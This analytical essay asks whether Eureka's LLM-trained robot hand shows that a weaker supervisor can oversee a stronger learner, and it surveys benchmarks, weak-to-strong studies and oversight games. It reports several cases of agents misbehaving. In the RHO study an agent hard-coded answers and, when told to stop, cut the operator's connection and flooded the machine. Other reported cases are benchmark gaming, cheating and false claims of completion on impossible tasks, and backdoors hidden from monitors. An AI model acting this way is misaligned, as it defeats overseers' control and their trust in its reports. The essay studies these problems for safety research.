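The hand results may depend heavily on the bonus, and training would lose that bonus if a person who watches only the finished policies replaced the programmed check.

The language model that writes the reward could also write the missing success check from the simulator's state, as the RF-Agent prompt already suggests. The check would run at full speed, and a person or a video model would only have to look at the results. A viewer could probably spot a check that was far too loose, such as one that accepted a cube 40 degrees off. A smaller error, like the loose tolerance in RF-Agent's Catch Abreast reward, would be hard to see among moving fingers.

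## Tests of whether a language model can produce the motion itself

Ma and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4 could have spun the pen itself. If it could have, Eureka would be poor evidence about supervising a learner whose skill exceeds the supervisor's.

The answer also depends on what counts as demonstrating a skill. It could mean any of these:

- live control, where the model sends joint commands while the object is moving;
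- controller code, which the model writes beforehand and which then moves the hand without it;
- a motion to copy, such as a list of hand poses or a recording of joint commands that another system can follow.

### Why a large model is too slow to spin a pen live

A pen that turns once a second moves through 36 degrees in a tenth of a second, and a pen that slips free falls about 5 centimetres in that time. Small errors also grow quickly. As a simpler case, take a pen of length $L$ standing on its end with a small tilt $\theta_0$. After $t$ seconds the tilt is roughly

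$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{\tfrac{3g}{2L}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 15-centimetre pen, a tilt of 1 degree becomes about 10 degrees after 0.3 seconds and about 70 degrees after half a second. The forces on a spinning pen are different, but a hand has a similarly short time to react when a fingertip slips.

Trained policies can react quickly because they are small networks that produce a new command about 12 to 60 times a second. A large language model writes its output one token at a time. The Shadow Hand needs 20 numbers per command, so at three tokens per number, 30 commands a second would take 1,800 tokens a second, with no time left for reading the sensors or reasoning about them. The model could send many commands in one reply, but if the pen slips halfway through, the remaining commands no longer match its position.

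Controller code avoids the delay. The model can take an hour to write it, and the finished program then reads the sensors and computes commands at the hand's control rate. Working out how the fingers should respond to each contact is still difficult, as it is for human engineers.

### Direct control, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 could already plan movements for a robot arm in 2023, the year Eureka was published. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (2023), Kwon, Di Palo and Johns had it predict dense sequences of end-effector poses, the positions and orientations of the tool or gripper at the end of the arm. Separate vision models located the objects. The 30 real-world tasks included opening a bottle cap and wiping a plate with a sponge. Kwon and colleagues conclude that language models understand low-level control well enough for a range of common tasks. In *Ground Manipulator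 Primitive Tasks to Executable Actions using Large Language Models* (2023), a language model chose target positions and forces, which the arm's controller converted into motor commands. Both methods leave the fast part of control to other software, and an end-effector pose doesn't specify what individual fingers do.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed manipulation tasks on physical robots by using camera images to choose end-effector targets and gripper commands.

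*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 456 hard tasks in simulation. A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs, look at the results and revise its work. The agents could control the robot directly, write a controller or train a policy. The table shows the success rates of the three strongest agents.

| Setting | Conditions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
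|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sensor readings only, usually no resets; the simulation waits for the agent | 33.6% | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| Realtime | As Standard, but the simulation keeps running | 31.5% | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Privileged | Exact simulator state and unlimited resets | 77.5% | 59.3% | 42.7% |

The rows cover different sets of tasks. On the 54 tasks that have both a Standard and a Realtime test, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 in the Standard test, where the simulation waits for the model, and 17 in the Realtime test, where it doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

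The agents' choice of method is the clearest evidence that speed limits direct control, in which the model sends a short batch of actions and then checks the cameras or sensors. Agents used direct control in 61% of sampled attempts when the simulation waited for them, but used a program in 97% when it kept running. In a badminton match, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that tracked the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. It revised the program during pauses in play and won 11–4. The simulated robots accept between 5 and 500 commands a second, depending on the task, and only a program can keep up with the higher rates.

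Direct control does work when the object can stay still while the model works out its next command, which a spinning pen can't do. In one such task, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra guide a metal loop along a bent wire with a physical robot arm, using commands such as up, left and rotate. Its average progress before touching the wire rose from 65.0% in the first four trials to 93.8% in the last four, and it completed the wire in two of the eight.

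### Controllers written by coding agents

Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, moved the model's work to before the trial. A search program repeatedly gives a coding agent a folder of robot-control code to improve:

1. The agent edits the files, runs them in the simulator and reads the errors.
2. The search program scores the new version on a small batch of trials and normally accepts it only if it earns more shaped reward than the old one.
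3. It keeps a pool of versions that do best on different validation trials, so a version that is good at one task can survive even if it is poor at others.
4. At the end, it selects the version with the highest average reward.

This reverses Eureka's division of labour, because the benchmark supplies the shaped reward and the language model writes the policy.

With GPT-5.5 as the coding agent, the selected program succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials across seven simulated tasks, without calling a language model during the trials. Its success rate was at least 98% for lifting a cube, stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, 86% for passing an object between two arms, and only 1% for fitting a nut, which probably needs the most precision.

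Much of these controllers' quality came from repeated testing against a score that people supplied, as with Eureka's rewards. The full search took 200 rounds and cost $2,821 in model use. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues instead gave coding agents a single session of unlimited length, the resulting programs succeeded in 13% to 30% of trials, depending on the model.

People also built the tools that the programs call to recognise objects, plan grasps and move the arm. *CaP-X* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that success across 12 models falls as such tools are removed. RHO's tasks all involve arms picking up and placing objects, so its results don't show whether a coding agent could write a controller for fingers.

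In early runs, agents wrote solutions for particular trials into the code. When told to stop, one agent instead cut off the operator's remote connection and flooded the computer with processes. To protect the experiment, Elmaaroufi and colleagues then put the scoring code where the agent couldn't reach it. In Eureka, by contrast, GPT-4 could only submit reward code.

### Tests with multi-finger hands

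Wang and colleagues' DexHandExam tasks for robot hands include turning book pages, opening jars and inserting a USB stick. In DexToolBench, a hand must grasp a tool and move it through a series of target poses.

The dexterous-hand tasks were among the harder ones. The eight agents made 320 attempts at the core DexToolBench tests across the Standard and Privileged settings, and at least 82% failed. On DexHandExam, at least 65% of 368 attempts failed. The most common fault was that the hand never made the contact the task needed.

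Two DexToolBench failures by Claude Opus 5.5 resemble the difficulties of handling a pen. It picked up a brush and reached the first five of 38 poses, but the next required a quarter turn about the brush's long axis, which its grip didn't allow, and the brush flew out of the hand. With a screwdriver, it couldn't determine how far the handle had rolled, and it used all 20 permitted resets without reaching any pose. Among the successes, Gemini 4 Argon opened a jam jar from sensor readings alone, which every other agent failed to do.

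Wang and colleagues also report failure rates for stages that require in-hand adjustment, which means moving an object with the fingers without letting go. Agents that reached such a stage failed there 29% of the time in the Privileged setting and 70% in the Standard setting. These rates come from four groups of tasks and are approximate, because language models judged the failures from video and logs.

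The Privileged figure is the better comparison with Eureka, whose learner also had exact state and could start again after every drop. The figure suggests current agents can produce some in-hand motion under those conditions. But these adjustments may be much easier than spinning a pen, where the fingers must repeatedly release and catch the pen. The dexterous-hand tasks also appear to have no Realtime tests, so the results don't cover live control of a hand while the object keeps moving.

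### Writing a controller compared with training a policy

A simulated football match allows a rough comparison between a model's own controllers and the policies it can train. Each agent controlled two humanoid robots joint by joint and had up to four hours to prepare and play. One version of the task provided a graphics processor and a reinforcement-learning library, while the other provided neither.

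| Result | With training tools | Without training tools |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, Standard and Realtime | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts that trained a policy by reinforcement learning | 17 | 0 |
| Wins | 4 | 0 |

All four wins used trained policies. In the Standard setting, GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 using policies it had trained and tactics it had written by hand. Without the training tools, it wrote a walking controller and lost 3–13, and its robots fell 59 times.

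This comparison comes much closer to testing the premise than anything in Eureka, because the same model tried both programming the motion itself and training a learner to produce it. The result suggests that a model can train a learner to do something it can't program well itself. However, the version with training tools also included copies of the match to practise on and an example of how to train a walking policy, and Wang and colleagues say the comparison can't separate the effects of the three. It also covers only one task, which involves legs rather than fingers.

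### A motion for another system to copy

In most Privileged tests, the agent submits a list of low-level robot actions, which a separate program replays in a fresh copy of the simulator. A list that passes is a demonstration of the task. Wang and colleagues also describe *EmbodiedSWE*, another 2026 benchmark, which turns coding agents' successful solutions into demonstrations for training other policies. Current models can therefore produce demonstrations for at least some manipulation tasks.

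A recording is weaker evidence than a trained policy because it works from only one fixed starting position, and the agent may have found it by trying many variations in the simulator. A recording of a full pen spin would still refute the claim that the model can't demonstrate one.

A looser description of the motion may also help a learner. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to robot hands, using guidance from a vision-language model. GPT-4 could probably have written Eureka's list of pen orientations, but that list contains no finger movements for a learner to copy.

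### How far the premise holds

Neither GPT-4 nor current large models could plausibly process contact data and respond fast enough to control a robot hand in real time as it spins a pen, however well they understood the task.

For controller code and recorded motions, the premise that GPT-4 could not produce the motion itself was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it remains untested. Kwon and colleagues showed that GPT-4 knew something about moving a gripper, which is very different from coordinating five fingers. But GPT-4 might not have needed to know the finger movements. Charlesworth and Montana's planning program found partial pen spins by search, and GPT-4 might have been able to write a similar program.

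The premise is much less certain for current agents. In the Privileged setting, 114 of the 549 sampled programs ran many simulated attempts to find a motion that worked, which is broadly how that planner spun its pen. A current agent with exact state and unlimited resets could plausibly produce at least a short spin.

None of these studies reports a current model attempting Eureka's pen task. *Embodied First Exam* includes 22 tasks from MyoSuite, a simulation of muscle-driven limbs. It doesn't list them all and names no pen-spinning task, but one of them uses Baoding balls, which people roll around each other in the palm. So it is still unknown whether a current model could write a pen-spinning controller or would still need to train a learner to spin the pen.

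## What the results imply for supervising a more capable learner

If a language model can train a hand to do something the model can't do, perhaps people can train AI systems that surpass them and still get the behaviour they want. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Ma and colleagues don't list a solution to it among Eureka's contributions, although they do describe their method as compatible with human oversight. The oversight literature seems to make little use of Eureka either. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, for example, cite most of the main oversight proposals but not Eureka. The argument from Eureka would run roughly like this:

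1. GPT-4 could not have produced the motion itself.
2. The simulated hand learned the motion.
3. GPT-4's reward code taught the hand.
4. What worked for GPT-4 and a simulated hand should also work for other supervisors and other learners, including people and AI systems more capable than people.

If all four are true, people can train a system that surpasses them to do what they intend.

Premise 1 is safe to assume for live control but untested for controller code. The argument can hold without it, because OpenAI's engineers couldn't have supplied the joint commands for their 2018 cube task either, and their learner still found them. Premise 2 is well supported, at least in simulation.

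Premise 3 is doubtful because people wrote the score used to pick the winning reward, the list that defined the spin, and possibly a bonus that supplied much of the training signal. Both GPT-4 and people's checks shaped what the hand learned, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Premise 4 depends on why the method worked. If it worked because checking a result is easier than producing it, the method should also work on other tasks with that property, but if the reason was that a simulator provides nearly perfect checks, it will work on far fewer tasks.

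### Checking can be easier than performing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues made the best case for premise 4 in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), five years before Eureka. They proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback to predict how that user judges outcomes, and then training an agent on the model's scores. They assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, users can train agents to do things the users can't do themselves.

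Supervising a more capable learner by judging outcomes should work because the supervisor doesn't have to work out which earlier actions led to a result (the credit assignment problem). Someone who judges a pen spin can reward the completed turn and leave reinforcement learning to find the finger movements. Leike and colleagues add that agents trained on demonstrations don't usually become much better than people.

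The assumption that evaluation is easier than generation has exceptions. Checking a yes-or-no answer takes the same work as producing it, because the user has to know the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to write. Leike later claimed more broadly, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general principle that also applies to alignment research. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, notes that evaluation isn't necessarily easier, and that when it isn't, splitting a task into parts and giving the evaluator AI assistance won't work.

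Leike and colleagues suggest recursive reward modelling for outcomes that are too complex for the user to judge. The user trains an agent on a simpler task, then uses it to help judge the next agent's work, and so on. They describe the method as a research direction that might fail.

The user in Leike's scheme judges outcomes, but in Eureka the success score did that. Ma and colleagues point out that this score lacks credit assignment, and GPT-4 helped with that by writing and revising shaped rewards. GPT-4 therefore did part of the work that Leike's user is supposed to be able to skip.

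The hand results support Leike's assumption, because people could define a correctly turned cube without knowing which finger should move. But a human supervisor, not GPT-4, made checking easy in this case.

### The value of an exact judge

Ma and colleagues call the success score the ground truth, and on the cube task it nearly is. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the learner's skill. A test for an error below 0.1 radian works equally well for a hand that drops the cube at once and for one far more skilled than any person's.

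If a search trains 80 policies whose true quality follows a bell curve, an exact judge picks one that is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality picks one that averages half of that, or 1.2. Training 400 policies instead of 80 raises this to about 1.5, which an exact judge reaches with ten policies.

Those figures assume the judge's errors are random. If the judge has a consistent blind spot, a larger search can make the result worse. Suppose one policy in a hundred exploits the blind spot and gets the top rating. A larger search is more likely to include such a policy and choose it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links such failures to Goodhart's law, which it describes as the tendency of an imperfect measure to break down under strong optimisation.

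Eureka is a strong optimiser, so its results depend on an accurate success score. A mistake in GPT-4's reward code affected only the candidates that contained it, but a mistake in the success score would have affected every comparison between candidates.

### Training on a weak model's labels

The hand studies never tested what happens when the supervisor's judgement is the weak point. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this directly at OpenAI, with a small language model in the role of the human supervisor and a much larger one as the learner:

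1. They trained a small model on correct answers to part of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a large model on those labels. This is the student.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the best result they could expect. This is the ceiling.

They then computed the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovered:

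$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{achieved} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, recovery is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 0. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score.

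The models ranged over a factor of about ten million in the computing power used to train them. Nearly every student beat its supervisor, but recovery varied a lot by task:

| Task | Recovery with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
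| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the answers without the ratings, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The last task is the closest to supervision, because the student learns to judge answers as a reward model does. It also has the worst recovery. With the example's 60% supervisor and 90% ceiling, 10% recovery would give a student that is right 63% of the time. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

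One explanation for the gains is that a large student model has already learned much of what it needs about language before it sees any labels, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. The student can then answer correctly where the supervisor was wrong. But when the student was much more capable than the supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did.

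Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) formalize this explanation in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They describe earlier results in which a student that starts from random weights fails to learn from a weak supervisor, and prove that the student can succeed if pre-training places it close enough to a good solution. Its performance then rises until the supervisor's bias limits it.

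Eureka's hand policies started from random weights, so this mechanism can't explain their success. A policy with no prior knowledge of cubes can't detect and ignore a sign error in a reward formula. The policies could surpass their supervisor because the simulator computed the consequences of each action and, if there was a bonus, the success check rewarded correct results. Without the exact check, the hand policies have no prior knowledge to rely on, while Burns's student still has some. So neither experiment is good evidence that the other method would work.

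The weak-to-strong experiments also needed an exact check to compute recovery, though the student didn't train on it. A task that nobody can answer reliably would have no ceiling to compare with. Burns and colleagues give two other reasons their results may be too optimistic. Future models may be much better at predicting what people will say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy. The students in the experiments had also probably seen many of the tasks in their pre-training text, whereas superhuman abilities may not appear in any text.

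### Weak supervision since 2025

Later work has mostly confirmed that the quality of the supervisor matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that come mainly from the weak model and the training objective, and it advises against training the student for too long. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that a student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This fits Burns's finding that students improved when encouraged to trust their own answers.

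Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that students can also end up worse than their supervisors, and often do when the data changes between training and use. In the example above, a student that fell to 55% would have a recovery of −0.17. Their method trains a student on several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on changed data, and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) addresses the similar problem of working out which of a supervisor's labels are correct. It cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise learning when the data changes.

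This kind of failure matters because a supervisor is most useful on tasks it hasn't practised. A learned judge might become less accurate when a new policy turns a cube in an unfamiliar way, but a program that measures the cube's angle doesn't.

The highest recovery figure, 0.97, comes from Anthropic. In 2026, two of its researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached 0.23 on a chat dataset. A team of Claude agents then spent five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 90%, the two students would be right about 67% and 89% of the time. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, probably several times what the two researchers worked in their week.

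Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, take this as a sign that automating such research is already practical. But the agents searched for a method much as Eureka searches for reward code. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the nine agents had access to an evaluation server. It probably returned recovery scores, in which case the agents chose between methods using correct labels, even though the students learned from weak ones. The site's headline also says that the results vanished in production, so the winning method may have suited the benchmark more than the problem. The experiment is good evidence that agents can find a training method when they have a reliable score, but much weaker evidence that they could do so without one.

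### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels and colleagues measured how a supervisor's success depends on how far behind it is. They set language models against each other in four games. One side, the Guard, has to catch or stop the other, which they call Houdini. They gave every model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two ratings, the Guard's chance of winning is

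$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in the games with its general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They fitted a line with up to three parts: one where the model is too weak to play at all, one where skill rises with general ability, and one where extra ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses.

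These fits give an estimate of the Guard's success when Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that Houdini hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

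The figure for Debate looks best, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. All the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

The estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if one jump across the whole gap works 30% of the time and each of two half-sized jumps works 60% of the time, using two stages works 36% of the time, only slightly more often. Engels and colleagues found that more stages help when the Guard's skill rises faster with general ability than Houdini's does. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's skill rises faster, and a single stage is best at large gaps.

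These are rough estimates from simplified games. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, the wargame is a role-play with a language model as referee, and people could often spot the hidden faults in the code at a glance. Stronger models did better in Backdoor Code mainly because their faulty programs worked, not because they hid the faults better. Still, the results show that a capability gap can matter a great deal when the supervisor has to rely on its own judgment. The gap between GPT-4 and the hand never had this effect, because the hand was judged by its success score.

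### Four differences between the cases

The table compares the simulated hand with these experiments and with two uses of AI agents in alignment research. In the first, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude agents use training to correct a known fault in a model, such as flattering its users, and the fix is tested on benchmarks chosen in advance. The second is a proposal, discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026), for AI agents to help assess whether the next, more capable generation is safe to deploy.

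| Case | Who defines success? | Are errors visible? | Are attempts cheap and reversible? | Can the learner influence the measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hand (Ma and colleagues) | People, in code that reads exact state | Drops and missed targets are; flaws in the check may not be | Yes | Only by moving the hand and object |
| Weak labels (Burns and colleagues) | A weak model in training, correct answers in the final test | To the researchers, but not to the weak model | Yes | No |
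| Oversight games (Engels and colleagues) | Game rules, test programs or a referee model | Usually to the researchers, but often not to the Guard | Yes | Yes, by hiding or persuading |
| Correcting known faults (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) | Benchmarks chosen in advance | If the benchmark covers them | Mostly | Yes, for example by training on the test data |
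| Assessing the next AI (Bowkis and colleagues) | People and agents, from indirect evidence | Often not | Trials in safe settings are; deployment may not be | Possibly |

Conditions are easier for the hand on all four points. A search can drop millions of simulated pens and use up only computing time, so one success in hundreds of attempts is enough. A physical hand is a little harder to supervise because someone has to pick up the pen, but dropping it doesn't lead to any loss of control.

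Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is where the assessment of advanced AI differs most. Scientists have usually corrected their mistakes by trying things and finding that they don't work. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. Researchers can't put the system in a position to cause serious harm to find out whether it would, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about whether the system would cause serious harm. In the cube task, that judgement is almost trivial because the test measures nearly the same thing the researchers want to know.

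### Learners with a model of their supervisor

A pen-spinning policy has no information about GPT-4 or how anyone will use its score. It can exploit a flaw in the reward only if it happens to make a movement that triggers the flaw. It also can't tell a test from ordinary use, so its behaviour in a test is good evidence of what it will do in the same situation later.

Agents built on language models can know the rules of a test and may have access to its files. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had such agents improve other language models. All of them showed awareness that they shouldn't train on the test data. One agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex Max, still repeatedly gamed a benchmark of how well models call software functions, for three of the four models it was improving. This may not have been deliberate, since the paper describes the agent as often failing to recognise what was allowed. *Automated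 Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also tests for cheating, including methods that secretly use benchmark data but pass an automated review.

Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5, in 29% of samples, falsely claimed to have finished.

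A learner that can predict its supervisor might behave well only when it expects a check, so its test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Leike and colleagues listed this in 2018 as the "absent supervisor" problem. Measurements of a learner's behaviour could also become less accurate as its skill grows, which can't happen when measuring the cube's angle. None of the hand experiments could have detected either problem.

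The learner doesn't have to intend any of this. Bowkis and colleagues set aside agents that sabotage their work and argue that training for human approval is enough to cause trouble. Suppose half of an agent's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. Of 100 errors, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones get through, so 89% of the remaining errors are subtle. Training that rewards whatever passes review pushes the agent further toward subtle errors. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

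### How far tests and proofs reach

Many useful tasks do have reliable checks. Tests can catch errors in a program, and a small program can verify each step of a formal proof, however clever the system that wrote the proof. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment as crisp tasks, meaning experts can agree on whether the result is right. The lesson from Eureka carries over to such tasks, and the supervisor may not need to be nearly as capable as the learner.

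Proofs are the strongest case, but a proof checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Someone still has to check that the theorem expresses what they wanted to know. If the theorem states that a controller keeps a pen within 10 centimetres of the palm, the proof does not rule out a pen that stays close but never turns.

Tests also cover only some inputs. In the Backdoor Code game, every successful backdoor passes the program's original tests but gives a wrong result on an input that Houdini chose. If a program takes a 64-bit number and misbehaves on just one value, a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of hitting it. Tests work much better against accidental faults, which usually affect more than one input, than against deliberately hidden ones.

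Reliable checks can support a lot of work by systems more capable than their supervisors, including some alignment research, but they don't settle whether passing a set of tests means that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents to make such judgements. Researchers could train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, though nobody can directly measure whether it did. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studies a similar question about limiting human supervision to easier tasks. Researchers could also improve the supervision, for instance by splitting a judgement into parts that people can check.

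Splitting supervision into parts still leaves the work of combining them, and their errors may be correlated. If ten independent tests each miss a fault 10% of the time, all ten miss it about once in ten billion cases. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all miss the fault when it is false, the chance of missing the fault is at least 5%.
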